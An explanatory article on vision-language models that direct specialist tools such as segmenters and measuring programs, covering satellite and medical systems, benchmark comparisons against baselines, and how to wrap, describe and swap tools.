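# Vision-language models that coordinate specialist tools

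## What it means for a general model to direct specialist tools

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can be an answer for a person or an instruction to another program, so a VLM can direct other software. In such a system, the VLM is the *central model*, also called an orchestrator in the research literature. It chooses which programs to run, reads what they return and composes the final answer. A *specialist* is a model or other program that the central model directs to do one narrow task, such as detecting tumours or measuring an area. A *tool call* is one request from the central model to a specialist, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments, and the *tool output* is what the specialist returns.

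### What the programs take in and return

| Program | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | Images and text | Text: an answer or a tool call |
| Detector | An image, often with the names of the objects to find | A list of boxes, each with corner coordinates, a label and usually a confidence score |
| Segmentation model | An image, often with a name, point or box that indicates the object | A mask: a grid the size of the image, with 1 for each pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere |
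| Feature extractor | An image | A long list or grid of numbers that encodes the content, without a label |

A bounding box is enough for counting cars, but measuring their area requires a mask. A car 4.5 m long spans 15 pixels when each pixel covers 0.3 m of ground, according to *GeoScope* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about very large satellite images. If the car is 1.8 m wide, it is 6 pixels across and fills 90 pixels. When it stands diagonally, an upright box around it measures about 15 pixels on each side and contains some 220 pixels, more than half of which are tarmac.

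Features are harder to use because they are numbers that people can't interpret directly. Images with similar features tend to have similar content, so a program can compare the features or feed them to a small classifier. A central model that takes in only images and text needs such a program to turn the features into a label or a similarity score.

One obstacle to having the VLM do all the work itself is the form of the output. A segmentation mask has a value for every pixel, and *RemoteAgent* (2026), on another satellite-imagery system, hands segmentation to an outside model on the grounds that such dense output overloads a network that produces text. Another obstacle is resolution. *GeoScope* works with a scene 10,000 pixels on a side, shrunk to 2.5 million pixels so that the VLM can take it in whole. This reduces the car from 15 pixels across to about two. Cropping helps a good deal,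 since the car spans about 45 pixels in a 256-pixel square of the same scene enlarged threefold. Small objects therefore do not by themselves require a specialist, but an exact outline usually does.

### One question from start to finish

*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its satellite-imagery system with the task of measuring the area of the small vehicles in an image. The central model has to work out that it needs an outline of the vehicles and a scale, and then request both.

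A call to the system's perception tool specifies the image path, the objects to find and the type of result. A call to its measuring tool specifies the quantity (area), the unit and the ground sampling distance, which is the number of metres each pixel covers. The measuring tool uses geometry produced by a specialist tool. If a VLM estimated the coordinates itself, the system marks them as approximate and does not allow them to be used for measurement.

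The segmentation model returns a mask. From there on the work is arithmetic, and an ordinary program does it. With *N* pixels in the mask and a ground sampling distance of *g* metres, the area is

*A* = *N* × *g*²

The car above covers 90 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, so its area is 90 × 0.09 = 8.1 m². Because the calculation squares *g*, a central model that passes 0.6 instead of 0.3 will get four times the true area, even from a perfect mask. The central model then receives the result and puts it into a sentence.

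In the published case, the first result was 506.626 m² because the mask included a swimming pool. No program reported a fault, so this was a *silent error*, a wrong output from a tool that ran normally. A check of the mask against the image revealed the pool, and the system refined the mask with SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model. The new area was 34.170 m², within the accepted range of 29.40 to 35.94 m². At the car size used here, that is roughly four cars, while the first result would have been more than sixty.

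### The loop of reasoning, calling and reading

Most of these systems run on a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced for language models without any images. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". The model writes a short piece of reasoning, then an action. An outside program carries out the action and appends the result to the text so far. The model reads the whole text again and writes the next piece of reasoning, and so on until it writes an answer. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the history after step *t* is

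*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the call, *R*ₜ is what the tool returned and ⊕ means "append". Reasoning steps change nothing outside the model. Their only effect is on the text that the model reads next. RSure-Agent ends the loop after ten calls if no answer has come by then.

In the first experiments, PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, could take three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, and finish. The gains in accuracy were small and uneven. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles, the loop of reasoning and acting scored 27.4%, compared with 25.7% for acting without written reasoning and 29.4% for reasoning without lookup. On FEVER, which tests claim verification, the loop scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone.

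In a hand count of sampled failures on HotpotQA, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could look things up. But faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47%, often with the model stuck repeating the same thought and action. The loop of reasoning and lookup bases answers on information from outside the model, but it also introduces its own kind of failure. Models have improved greatly since PaLM, yet RSure-Agent still has a rule that catches repeated calls.

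Every turn of the loop produces text, which a developer can save as a *trace*, a record of every call, argument, output and reasoning step in one case. *ThinkGeo* (Shabbir, Munir and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around such records, with 436 satellite and aerial tasks and 14 tools. The questions never name a tool. Each task has a reference trace, so the test can score the choice of tool and the arguments separately from the final answer.

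### Pipelines, score fusion and built-in experts

People confuse this arrangement with several others that also combine specialists. In a *fixed pipeline*, a programmer sets the order of the tools in advance. In *MM-REACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example of the practice they wanted to automate: run a tagging model on a photograph, and if the tags include "people", run a model that recognises celebrities. A pipeline for vehicle area would always segment, count and multiply. Its programmer can test every path through it, and few alternatives are better for a question that arrives thousands of times in the same form. But it has no path for finding which vehicle is nearest the pool. A central model puts a path together when the question comes in, so nobody can list and test all the paths beforehand.

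*Score fusion* merges numbers by a rule. For example, three programs might each estimate the probability that a photograph is a forgery and return 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the merged score is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.59, and a threshold turns that into a verdict. The same scores always give the same verdict, and one can measure the rule's error rate. But the rule only works if all the programs answer the same question on comparable scales. It can't combine a mask with a line of text from a road sign, and it can't allow for the first program doing badly on night photographs unless someone has built that in. A central model can take such a fact into account, though it may not do so correctly.

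The last alternative places the experts inside the network. *From Structure to Synergy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how vision-language models perceive images, describes Eagle, MouSi and MoME as models of this type. Each contains several image encoders that specialise in tasks such as reading text, detection or segmentation. The network fuses their features and projects them into the language model. The model doesn't call the encoders as tools, and they produce no separate output, so a person who doubts the answer has no box or mask to check.

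*TerraScope* (2026) describes a model that produces segmentation masks while it reasons. In the sample dialogue, it segments the forest in an image, counts about 3,450 of 10,000 pixels and answers 35%. The steps resemble those of a general model that calls a separate segmenter, but here one model does both the segmenting and the reasoning, so a developer can't simply replace the segmenter with a better one.

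Real systems mix these designs. *Mixture of Cognitive Experts in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wijaya and Cheung, 2026) uses a language model to select experts for each question, as a central model would. The answering model then receives the experts' findings both as short written statements with reference numbers and as features. An adapter (a small connecting network) resizes the features to match the main image encoder's grid and blends them in. Fusion can also happen inside a single tool. RSure-Agent's scene classifier combines four phrasings of each candidate label, and the central model receives only the result.

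The arrangement with a central model differs from others in that a general model chooses the tool calls for each question and gets back results that both it and a person can read.

### From text-only planners to models that take images

The idea became popular in 2023, when ChatGPT accepted only text. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin et al., 2023) connected it to 22 visual models for describing, generating and editing pictures. ChatGPT received only the filename of each image. The prompt included the instruction that it "must use tools to observe images rather than imagination", and each new file's name recorded the operation that produced it and the original file it came from.

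MM-REACT worked in a similar way. When ChatGPT wrote the word "Assistant," followed by a request and a file path, a pattern-matching program extracted the request and ran the appropriate model. An object detector returned each box as text, giving the object's name and four coordinates. ChatGPT could sometimes use these to work out which object was on the left.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) separated planning from execution, using models from Hugging Face, a public model repository. ChatGPT first split the request into tasks and noted which depended on which. It then chose a model for each task from a shortlist ranked by downloads, based on the models' written descriptions. After the models had run, it summarised the results. ChatGPT made the plan before seeing any results, but it made a new one for each request instead of following a fixed pipeline.

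VisProg, by Gupta and Kembhavi, and ViperGPT, by Surís and colleagues, took a different approach in the same year. According to Shen and colleagues, both use a language model to turn a question about an image into steps of Python code that call the vision models.

These papers showed that a general model could direct specialist tools, but gave less evidence of how well it did so. Yang and colleagues wrote that they lacked the annotated benchmarks to evaluate MM-REACT systematically, so they relied on worked examples. They also noted that turning visual signals into words might not suit every task, and that the whole system was limited when a tool was missing or made mistakes.

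The role of tools changed when central models began to take images as input. A text-only planner has no information about the picture without tools, so any correct output helps. A VLM can often answer unaided, so a call may be unnecessary or may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, measured this with Qwen3-VL-30B, an open-weight VLM, and six tools that included text reading, detection, segmentation and cropping. They made the model commit to an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. The remaining calls made no immediate difference. These results cover one model and five benchmarks, but the gains and losses were close enough to caution against assuming that more tools mean better answers.

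The central model can also check a tool's output against the image. A text-only planner that received "506.626 m²" could at most have checked whether the number was plausible. In RSure-Agent, a second copy of the central model, working in a separate context, compared the mask with the photograph and found the swimming pool.

### Where developers build such systems now

In medicine, specialist tools outline organs and tumours, classify scans and take measurements, and the central model turns their outputs into a finding or a draft report. In image forensics, the tools check images for traces of editing or AI generation, and the central model must reach a verdict and justify it. In robotics, some tool calls also move an arm or a vehicle, so a mistaken call can change the scene.

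For satellite imagery, *Earth-Agent* (2025) describes a ReAct system with 104 specialised tools and expert models. The system in *RemoteEvolver* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) can also search GitHub and Hugging Face for a specialist it lacks, install it and keep it for later tasks.

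## Deciding whether specialists will beat a single model

Builders give several reasons for calling specialists instead of relying on one model. A narrow model may be more precise on a hard task, such as predicting a rare mutation. A measuring program can calculate a tumour's area, which a VLM could only estimate. A hospital can add a device that regulators have already approved, and can test, update or replace one tool without changing the others. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) make similar arguments for a system that helps plan cancer treatment, and add that doctors can examine each tool's output separately.

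Easier approval and upkeep can justify specialists even where accuracy stays the same. But a hospital that has validated every tool still has to validate the central model, which may call the wrong tool or misread a correct result. The claims that specialists are more precise and better at measurement concern accuracy, so a builder can test them. The result depends heavily on what the system is compared with: the same model without tools, a model fine-tuned for the task (trained further on examples of it), one specialist alone, or a simple vote among several.

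### An oncology system compared with GPT-4 alone

Ferber and colleagues built their system around a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. The model could call MedSAM, which segments medical images, and GPT-4V, a second model that wrote reports on scans. Three classifiers predicted genetic features of a tumour from a microscope slide. The system also had a calculator, Google and PubMed searches, and OncoKB, a database that links mutations to drugs. After the tool calls, the system always searched a store of about 6,800 medical documents and then wrote an answer with citations.

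The test consisted of 20 invented patients, most with cancers of the digestive system. For one patient, the central model had MedSAM outline a tumour on two scans from different dates, passed both areas to the calculator and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. By the researchers' count, the 20 cases required 64 tool calls, and the system made 56 (87.5%). Four clinicians then checked the answers for 109 items that an oncologist would expect, such as a particular drug combination. The system's answers covered 95 (87.2%), and those of GPT-4 alone covered 33 (30.3%). The clinicians also judged 223 of the system's 245 statements correct and six potentially harmful.

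The 57-point gap is large, but the study's design doesn't show that the specialists caused it. GPT-4 alone had neither the tools nor the documents, and it had no access to the scans because this version took only text. The study lacks two obvious controls: GPT-4 with the documents but no tools, and a VLM that receives the images directly.

The figure for tool use is also uncertain. A call counted as required if the answer depended on it or if the question specified that tool, so the model had no real choice in some calls. With 64 calls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 94%, even assuming calls within a case are independent. Each case ran once, on one or two image slices that a radiologist had picked. The study did not check the tools themselves. It had no reference masks for MedSAM, and the slides came from the same public archive as the classifiers' training data.

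A test this small can show that the arrangement is feasible, and Ferber and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. A general model from early 2024 could chain these tools sensibly, but two open-weight models of the time mostly could not. Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls and Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%. A builder who wants to know whether a current VLM would need the same tools has to test a current VLM.

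### A CT benchmark with the missing controls

In *DeepTumorVQA*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran many of the comparisons that the oncology study lacks. Their benchmark has 476,000 questions about 9,262 abdominal CT scans, and they tested models on 10,000 of the questions. Radiologists outlined the organs and lesions and labelled the lesion types, and a program computed the correct answers from these annotations.

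The questions fall into four types. *Recognition* questions ask whether something is there, such as a lesion in the liver. *Measurement* questions ask for a quantity, such as an organ's volume or its density in Hounsfield units (HU), the standard CT scale. *Visual reasoning* questions require the model to count, locate or compare, for example to tell which kidney is larger. *Medical reasoning* questions add a clinical rule, such as classifying a spleen of 500 to 800 cm³ as moderately enlarged. All questions are multiple choice. Guessing scores 50% on recognition and 25% on measurement, where the wrong options are usually within 30% of the right value.

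A central model could take up to eight steps in a ReAct loop. It had a segmentation tool, a measuring tool (volume, density, diameter or count) and a lookup tool with 27 entries on clinical criteria. Chen and colleagues varied where the evidence came from:

- In *oracle* mode, the tools returned values from the radiologists' outlines, so every output was correct by definition.
- In *predicted* mode, the values came from TotalSegmentator, an automatic segmentation model.
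- In *vision-only* mode, the central model could request enlarged crops of an organ and look up criteria, but it got no measurements.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight VLM.

| Condition | All | Recognition | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 38.5 | 58.4 | 29.3 | 38.4 | 27.4 |
| Image and perfect tools | 48.5 | 50.1 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 52.3 |
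| The same, without the measuring tool | 32.3 | 57.1 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
| The same, with 10% noise in measurements | 38.3 | 45.9 | 39.6 | 30.9 | 45.5 |
| Measurements only, no image | 54.4 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 59.1 |

The ten points that perfect tools added came entirely from measurement and medical reasoning. Visual reasoning did not change, and recognition fell by eight points, although the model could call a tool that returned a perfect mask of every lesion. Removing the measuring tool lowered the score by 16 points to 32.3%, below that of the model with no tools. The rows for noise and for the missing measuring tool rest on only about 850 to 1,150 questions, but the 16-point drop is well outside the resulting margin of roughly three points either way.

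With the same perfect tools, Gemini-3-Flash rose from 38.8% to 61.9%, while Meissa-4B, a small medical model trained for tool use, rose only from 38.2% to 46.0%.

Crops were a poor substitute for measurements. In vision-only mode, Meissa-4B fell from 38.2% to 31.5% and Gemini-3-Flash lost 3.5 points, while Qwen3.5-9B gained 1.8. One case suggests why a crop, which enlarges an organ without measuring it, can lower accuracy. Asked for the volume of a right kidney, Meissa-4B looked at the whole slices and guessed 170 to 190 cm³. With a crop, it took the kidney to be 10 cm long and 5 cm wide, applied the formula for an ellipsoid and got 105 cm³. The true volume was 203 cm³. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) reports smaller differences in the same direction. A trained medical model scored 69.5% with only a zoom tool, and 72.5% or 73.7% with a segmentation tool, depending on which of two it used.

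### Why numbers without the image scored higher

In the last row of the table, Qwen3.5-9B surprisingly did better without the image or the tools, largely because of how Chen and colleagues made the questions. If a program grades a spleen by its volume, "621 cm³" is all the model needs to answer, and the image can only distract it. The model also received all the measurements at once, so it couldn't skip one or get stuck collecting them. Part of its six-point advantage over perfect tools therefore probably comes from not having to call tools in a loop.

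This condition amounts to a fixed pipeline that measures everything and then asks the model once. It was the best arrangement in the study for an untrained Qwen3.5-9B, but Meissa-4B scored 33.0% with the same measurements, less than it scored from the image. Chen and colleagues also restrict the finding to questions of this kind, because ordinary radiology involves things their measurements leave out, such as the edges of a tumour or its response to treatment.

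The noise experiment shows how much accuracy such a system requires of its tools. Chen and colleagues replaced each true value *v* with

*v*′ = *v*(1 + *ε*)

where *ε* is a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall score fell to 38.3%, level with the image alone. Comparisons suffer because errors add up. A ratio of two noisy values has an error of about √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 14%. If the kidneys measure 187 and 196 cm³, this much noise reverses their order more than a third of the time. A spleen of 621 cm³, by contrast, has to come out about 20% too small before its grade changes.

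That is why medical reasoning still scored 45.5%, far above the 27.4% from the image alone. The overall gain disappeared because recognition and visual reasoning scores fell below those of the model without tools. A tool with a 10% error can therefore be well worth calling for one question and harmful for another.

Real segmentation reduced accuracy less than this artificial noise did. In predicted mode, Qwen3.5-9B kept about half of its gain, scoring 5.4 points higher than with the image alone. A version of Meissa-4B trained on tool use fell from 63.8% with perfect tools to 60.9%, which Chen and colleagues report as keeping 93% of the benefit. That figure overstates the segmenter's performance, because TotalSegmentator returned no lesion masks. On questions about whether the pancreas contains a lesion, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 66.5% without the correct masks, so better evidence can't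 explain the increase. The 12 question subtypes that involve only organs give a fairer estimate. Accuracy on those fell from 70.2% to 63.6%, which keeps 85% of the margin above a 25% guessing rate.

### Loops, and training on traces

Even with perfect tools, untrained models ran into the eight-step limit on 17–18% of questions. One question was whether a patient showed signs of high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver. By the fourth step, Meissa-4B had both values it needed, the liver's density and the spleen's volume. It then segmented both organs again, measured two things it didn't need, and ran out of steps without answering.

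The lookup tool was nearly useless. It accounted for 1.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls, and removing it raised the score from 48.5% to 51.6%, a difference at the edge of the margin of error. The model had apparently already learned the common thresholds.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops. Chen and colleagues trained Meissa-4B on 20,000 program-written example traces, each with the right calls in the right order, the real tool outputs and a worked conclusion. Step-limit failures dropped to 0.2% of questions, the average number of steps fell from 5.5 to 3.8, and accuracy with perfect tools rose from 46.0% to 63.8%. Traces that spelled out the arithmetic ("42.1 / 119.8 = 0.351, which is below 1.0") produced a model 7.8 points better than traces that ended in a generic sentence. Most of the remaining errors were wrong conclusions from correct tool outputs.

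### Fine-tuning the model to answer directly

Meissa-4B did better still without any tools. Fine-tuned on 428,000 question-answer pairs, it scored 66.3% from five slices of each scan. The trace-trained version scored 63.8% with perfect tools and 60.9% with automatic segmentation. Using tools was clearly better only for measurement, at 78.3% against 66.7%. Answering directly was better for visual reasoning, at 65.2% against 55.6%, and slightly better for medical reasoning, at 64.0% against 61.5%.

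The direct version had about 21 times as many training examples, and the traces came from only 283 scans. The traces also left out four kinds of visual reasoning question because the tools could not return the necessary information, such as which segment of the liver contains a lesion. Chen and colleagues did not compare the two methods on equal data, so their result does not show which one learns more from the same examples.

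The multiple-choice format may have helped the direct version too. The wrong values in a measurement question can be higher or lower than the right one, which is among the middle two about three times in four. A model that learned to pick a middle value would score 37.5% without looking at the scan. But this can't account for most of the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the options and trained Meissa-4B to write out its answers, it still scored 61.3%, with partial credit for close numbers. No untrained model scored above 36.4% on that version.

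Training a single model directly depends on having labels. The 428,000 answers took little work to generate, but only because radiologists had already outlined the organs and lesions. Outlining took an average of 25 minutes per scan for the organs and 15 minutes per lesion, or about 6,700 hours for the first pass over the whole collection. The argument for reuse is strongest for a team without such outlines, which can still call a segmentation model that someone else has trained. The directly trained model also returns only an answer, with no mask or measurement for a doctor to check.

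### Specialists alone, and simple votes

A system with a central model should also beat its own specialists. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, compared the options on judging whether a given disease was present in six sets of chest X-rays. They trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to coordinate six specialists. Missed findings and false alarms both lower the F1 score in the table.

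| Method | Mean accuracy | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, no tools | 0.750 | 0.530 |
| Hulu-Med, a medical VLM, no tools | 0.789 | 0.444 |
| Best single specialist (CheXzero) | 0.747 | 0.510 |
| Best specialist for each disease | 0.734 | 0.518 |
| Majority vote, ties count as "absent" | 0.776 | 0.528 |
| Trained central model | 0.822 | 0.578 |

The trained central model scored highest on both measures, but a vote that needs no training achieved almost two-fifths of its accuracy gain over the best specialist. The vote is sensitive to how ties are handled, and its accuracy fell to 0.709 when they counted as "present". Choosing the best specialist for each disease worked well on data like the training data (0.801 on one set) but scored only 0.492 on X-rays from another source. A single medical VLM had higher accuracy than any specialist or vote, although its low F1 makes it a doubtful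 choice for finding disease.

Specialists complement one another, but adding more brings diminishing returns. In *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026), the best single chest X-ray model got an overlap score of 40.7 out of 100 when marking the region of a finding. A learned choice among models reached 50.1, and a perfect choice would reach 56.2. On three of their X-ray sets, Gan and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 70.3% with one tool to 77.6% with three, but only to 77.8% with all six. On MedFlowBench, another medical benchmark, added tools often did not help either.

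The choice of baseline can determine whether tools appear to help or hurt. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, gave general models surgical images, a general-purpose segmentation tool and a searchable library of surgical texts and videos. One model, InternVL2.5-8B, scored 10.6 points lower at locating instruments in the full tool-using set-up than when it answered plainly. But when the prompts and the loop stayed the same and only the tools were switched on, its score rose by 8.1 points, so something else in the set-up had caused the loss.

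In this matched comparison, five models gained 1.4 to 9.7 points in identifying instruments and 4.6 to 26.2 in recognising actions. Ratings of safety and surgical skill went up for some models and down for others. The unmatched comparison is also less trustworthy because Zhang and colleagues picked test cases on which a panel of open-source models had done badly, so almost any change could raise those models' scores. All 14 open-source models improved at recognising actions, while the two commercial ones got worse. Even after the gains, the best F1 score for actions was 27.6%, below the 30.0% that naming the most common action every time would have scored.

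### Which questions to send to a specialist, and what to run first

A specialist is most likely to help when the answer depends on a quantity that is hard to judge by eye, and when the tool's error is small compared with the margin that decides the answer. People also struggle to measure by eye, and a radiologist with 13 years' experience got 40% of the measurement questions right in a sample from Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Before writing any code, a builder can take real cases and compare the specialist's typical error with the distance to the nearest threshold. That distance is 20% for the spleen above and 5% for the two kidneys.

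The case for specialists is weaker for yes-or-no recognition, at least with an untrained central model, and for overall judgements of quality or skill. Using tools for only some types of question can improve the overall score. If Qwen3.5-9B used perfect tools only for measurement and medical reasoning and answered the rest from the image, the scores in the table imply about 50.5% overall instead of 48.5%, with no tool calls on roughly 60% of the questions. This estimate assumes the questions can be sorted correctly, and it uses the same data to choose which types get tools and to score that choice.

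A fixed pipeline may be enough for a recurring question. In *Precision oncology*, a review of language models in cancer care, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the design to the complexity and risk of the task. They cite a system that improved accuracy by using a language model only to extract features from reports on the ovaries and an ordinary algorithm to compute the risk score.

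These baselines are worth running before anyone builds the full system, roughly from cheapest to dearest:

| Baseline | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer every time | The task looks solved only because one answer dominates |
| A current VLM with the image and no tools | The tools are unnecessary |
| Each specialist alone, and a majority vote | The central model adds nothing to its tools |
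| All measurements in one prompt | The loop costs more than it contributes |
| The same prompts and loop with the tools off | The gain comes from the prompts |
| The VLM fine-tuned on labelled answers | Training can replace the tools |

A team that trains its central model to use tools should also test the trained model with the tools switched off. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that, with a crop-and-zoom tool, most of the improvement came from the model's own ability, and that training mainly made the tool less harmful. That study covers a single tool, and a segmenter may behave differently. But harmful calls are common in untrained models, as the ToolGate figures showed, so a team could easily mistake a drop in harm for skill with tools.

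Using tools also makes answers slower. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Meissa-4B took 0.4 seconds to answer directly and about 5 seconds with tools after trace training. Qwen3.5-9B took 0.7 seconds directly, about 17 with perfect tools and about 55 with predicted ones. These runs looked up stored tool results. Reading the scan files each time would add 12 to 20 seconds per question, and a live system would also have to wait for the segmentation model. The two radiologists who tried the questions took 85 and 145 seconds per question, so a minute's wait for a tumour volume may be acceptable in a reading room. A batch of 10,000 questions would take about an hour with a small model that answers directly and about 42 hours with one that calls tools without stored results.

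## Connecting a specialist and adding new ones

A specialist from a public repository is usually a file of weights and some Python code, which a central model can't use directly. A developer has to write a *wrapper*, a small program that receives the tool call, runs the specialist and returns the result in a form the central model can read. Many of the faults a good wrapper prevents are silent errors that occur when two programs interpret the same number differently.

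### Inputs, units and coordinates

A *typed input* is an argument with a declared form, such as "a number, in metres per pixel". The wrapper can then reject a missing value or a word where a number belongs, but not a plausible mistake, such as the wrong scale in the earlier car example. If the image file records the scale, the wrapper can read it from there, so the central model doesn't have to supply it.

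File names cause similar trouble, because the central model has to reproduce a long path character by character. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) avoids this in a chest X-ray system by labelling the images "Figure 1", "Figure 2" and so on. The central model writes the short label, and the program looks up the path.

Tools that return positions need to state which coordinate format they use. The sample toolbox in *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) has two tools that locate cell nuclei in tissue images. One returns the centre of each nucleus, and the other returns a box as its top-left corner, width and height. Many programs describe a box by two opposite corners instead. If one of them receives [20, 20, 100, 100] from the second tool, it will end the box at pixel 100 rather than pixel 120,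 which shrinks the area from 10,000 to 6,400 pixels. Neither program is likely to report an error, because the numbers are valid in both formats.

Three-dimensional scans can differ in their reference frame. *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (Erdur, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain MRI in which scans must line up with a standard brain template. Most of the public scans used in the paper follow one template, but those taken after surgery for glioma, a type of brain tumour, follow another. One of the system's tools compares the file headers of the scan and the template so that the system can catch a mismatch before it segments anything.

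### When a tool returns nothing

An empty mask can mean that the scan contains no tumour, that the file failed to load, or that the model was not trained to outline tumours. A central model that treated the missing lesion masks in the CT benchmark as a sign of clean scans would have missed every lesion. A wrapper should therefore return a status code with each result that distinguishes "ran and found nothing" from "outside this tool's scope" and "failed to run".

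In *Picking the Right Specialist*, if a chest X-ray classifier never learned a given disease, the system records a null prediction and leaves that classifier out of the decision about that disease. *X-Ragent* (2026), another chest X-ray system, handles measurements separately from other tool outputs and passes them to the central model only through a path with a validity check. A wrapper can also return evidence for later checks, such as the image crop that a score came from.

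A success code means only that the program finished. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a review by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), points out that a successful call doesn't show that the system chose the right tool or interpreted the output correctly.

### The tool card

The central model also needs information about when to call each specialist. A *tool card* is a short description of what a specialist is for, where it fails and how to read its output. *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides one for every tool in its benchmark. The example below describes a program that writes radiology reports.

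| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Report generator |
| Ability | Writes a report from an image and any text, masks and labels that come with it |
| Property | Suitable only for head and neck X-rays |
| Compulsory input | The image |
| Optional input | Patient information, diagnosis, measurements, organ and lesion masks |
| Output | A report |
| Performance | A score from 0.4 to 0.88, which rises with the optional inputs |

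A central model can infer from this card that the tool is useless for a chest X-ray and that running a segmenter first might improve the report. But the card leaves out which patients the tool does badly on and the name of the dataset behind the 0.88 score, which doesn't mean much without it. A card for real use should include both, along with the units and coordinate convention of every number. In image forensics, developers also use such cards to help settle disagreements among detectors.

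### Why a mask has to become a picture

Segmentation tools often compress a mask into *run lengths*, which are counts of consecutive pixels inside or outside the object. Suppose the car from the earlier example lies horizontally in a crop 256 pixels wide. Its mask becomes a starting position followed by 15, 241, 15, 241 and so on, where 15 is the number of car pixels in each row and 241 is the number of other pixels before the car's next row. A program can rebuild the mask exactly from this list, but a central model that reads the list as text can't tell whether the shape covers the car or its shadow.

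*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a general system built with this problem in mind. After its object-finding tool runs, the wrapper draws the numbered masks on the image. The central model receives this overlay with a short description that gives the number of objects and their box coordinates, scaled from 0 to 1,000. The system keeps the exact masks in memory under a name.

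In one example, the tool finds five cabinets in a room. To find how far away they are, the central model runs a depth tool and then sends a plain-language request for the average depth within each cabinet's region. A separate session of the same model writes code that calculates the averages from the stored masks and depth values, rather than from the picture the central model gets to check.

The full system has nine tools. Zhou and colleagues tested it with eight central models on 22 benchmarks, and average scores rose by 9.7 to 12.6 points. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the eight, improved on every benchmark, and its average rose from 60.3 to 70.2. But six of the benchmarks test web search, and they account for about two-fifths of Astra's gain.

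To see which parts mattered, the researchers added them one at a time and tested each version on a smaller sample of the same benchmarks. The table gives average scores for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "General questions" covers both ordinary questions about images and tests for invented details.

| Set-up | 8B, all tasks | 8B, general questions | 32B, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 37.1 | 58.0 | 41.3 |
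| Tools with raw outputs and minimal descriptions | 40.8 | 52.4 | 45.6 |
| Readable outputs and full descriptions | 44.2 | 56.1 | 48.8 |
| Stored data, with images described in words | 44.9 | 57.5 | 49.1 |
| The images themselves, which later calls can reuse | 47.1 | 59.8 | 52.5 |

Raw outputs helped overall but lowered the smaller model's score on general questions by 5.6 points, so badly presented tools can be worse than none. Readable outputs and full descriptions recovered most of that loss, but the experiment added both in the same step, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The last step has the same problem because it lets the model both see the pictures and pass them to another tool.

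Rendering a wrong mask doesn't correct it. Another model, Kimi K3, assigned a main cause to each of 9,893 failed attempts by the 8B model. In only 3–8% of failures, depending on the type of task, was the main cause a correct output that the central model ignored or couldn't use. Wrong tool outputs caused 75% of failures in finding and counting objects. Yet fewer than 1% of all calls returned an error, so nearly all those wrong outputs must have looked like successes.

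The extra material also costs money. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, took in about 1,800 tokens (units of text or image) per question without the system and 17,400 with it. The cost of using the model rose from $0.58 to $0.92 per 1,000 questions, excluding the cost of running the tools.

### Swapping the program behind a tool

In OpenVLHarness, the central model calls a task, such as "find these objects", and a setting determines which program does it. Either SAM 3, a segmentation model, or Grounding DINO, a detector, can find the objects. The tools for reading text and estimating depth each have two interchangeable programs. A developer can switch between programs without changing the prompt or the form of the call.

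Zhou and colleagues ran every experiment with the default programs, so their results don't show how swapping programs affects accuracy. A shared interface also doesn't guarantee equivalent outputs. SAM 3 returns masks, whereas Grounding DINO returns only boxes. If Grounding DINO replaced SAM 3, the depth calculation for the cabinets would have to average over everything in each box, including the wall behind them. An interface should therefore specify which outputs every program must supply and which are optional.

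### Growing without retraining

The strongest claim for this design is that a system can gain tools without changes to its central model. He, Li and colleagues (2025) make this claim for *MedOrch*, a medical system with GPT-4o or o1-mini as its central model. A registry holds each tool's description, input and output formats, and usage examples. The system puts the registry into the central model's prompt, so adding a tool requires only a new entry.

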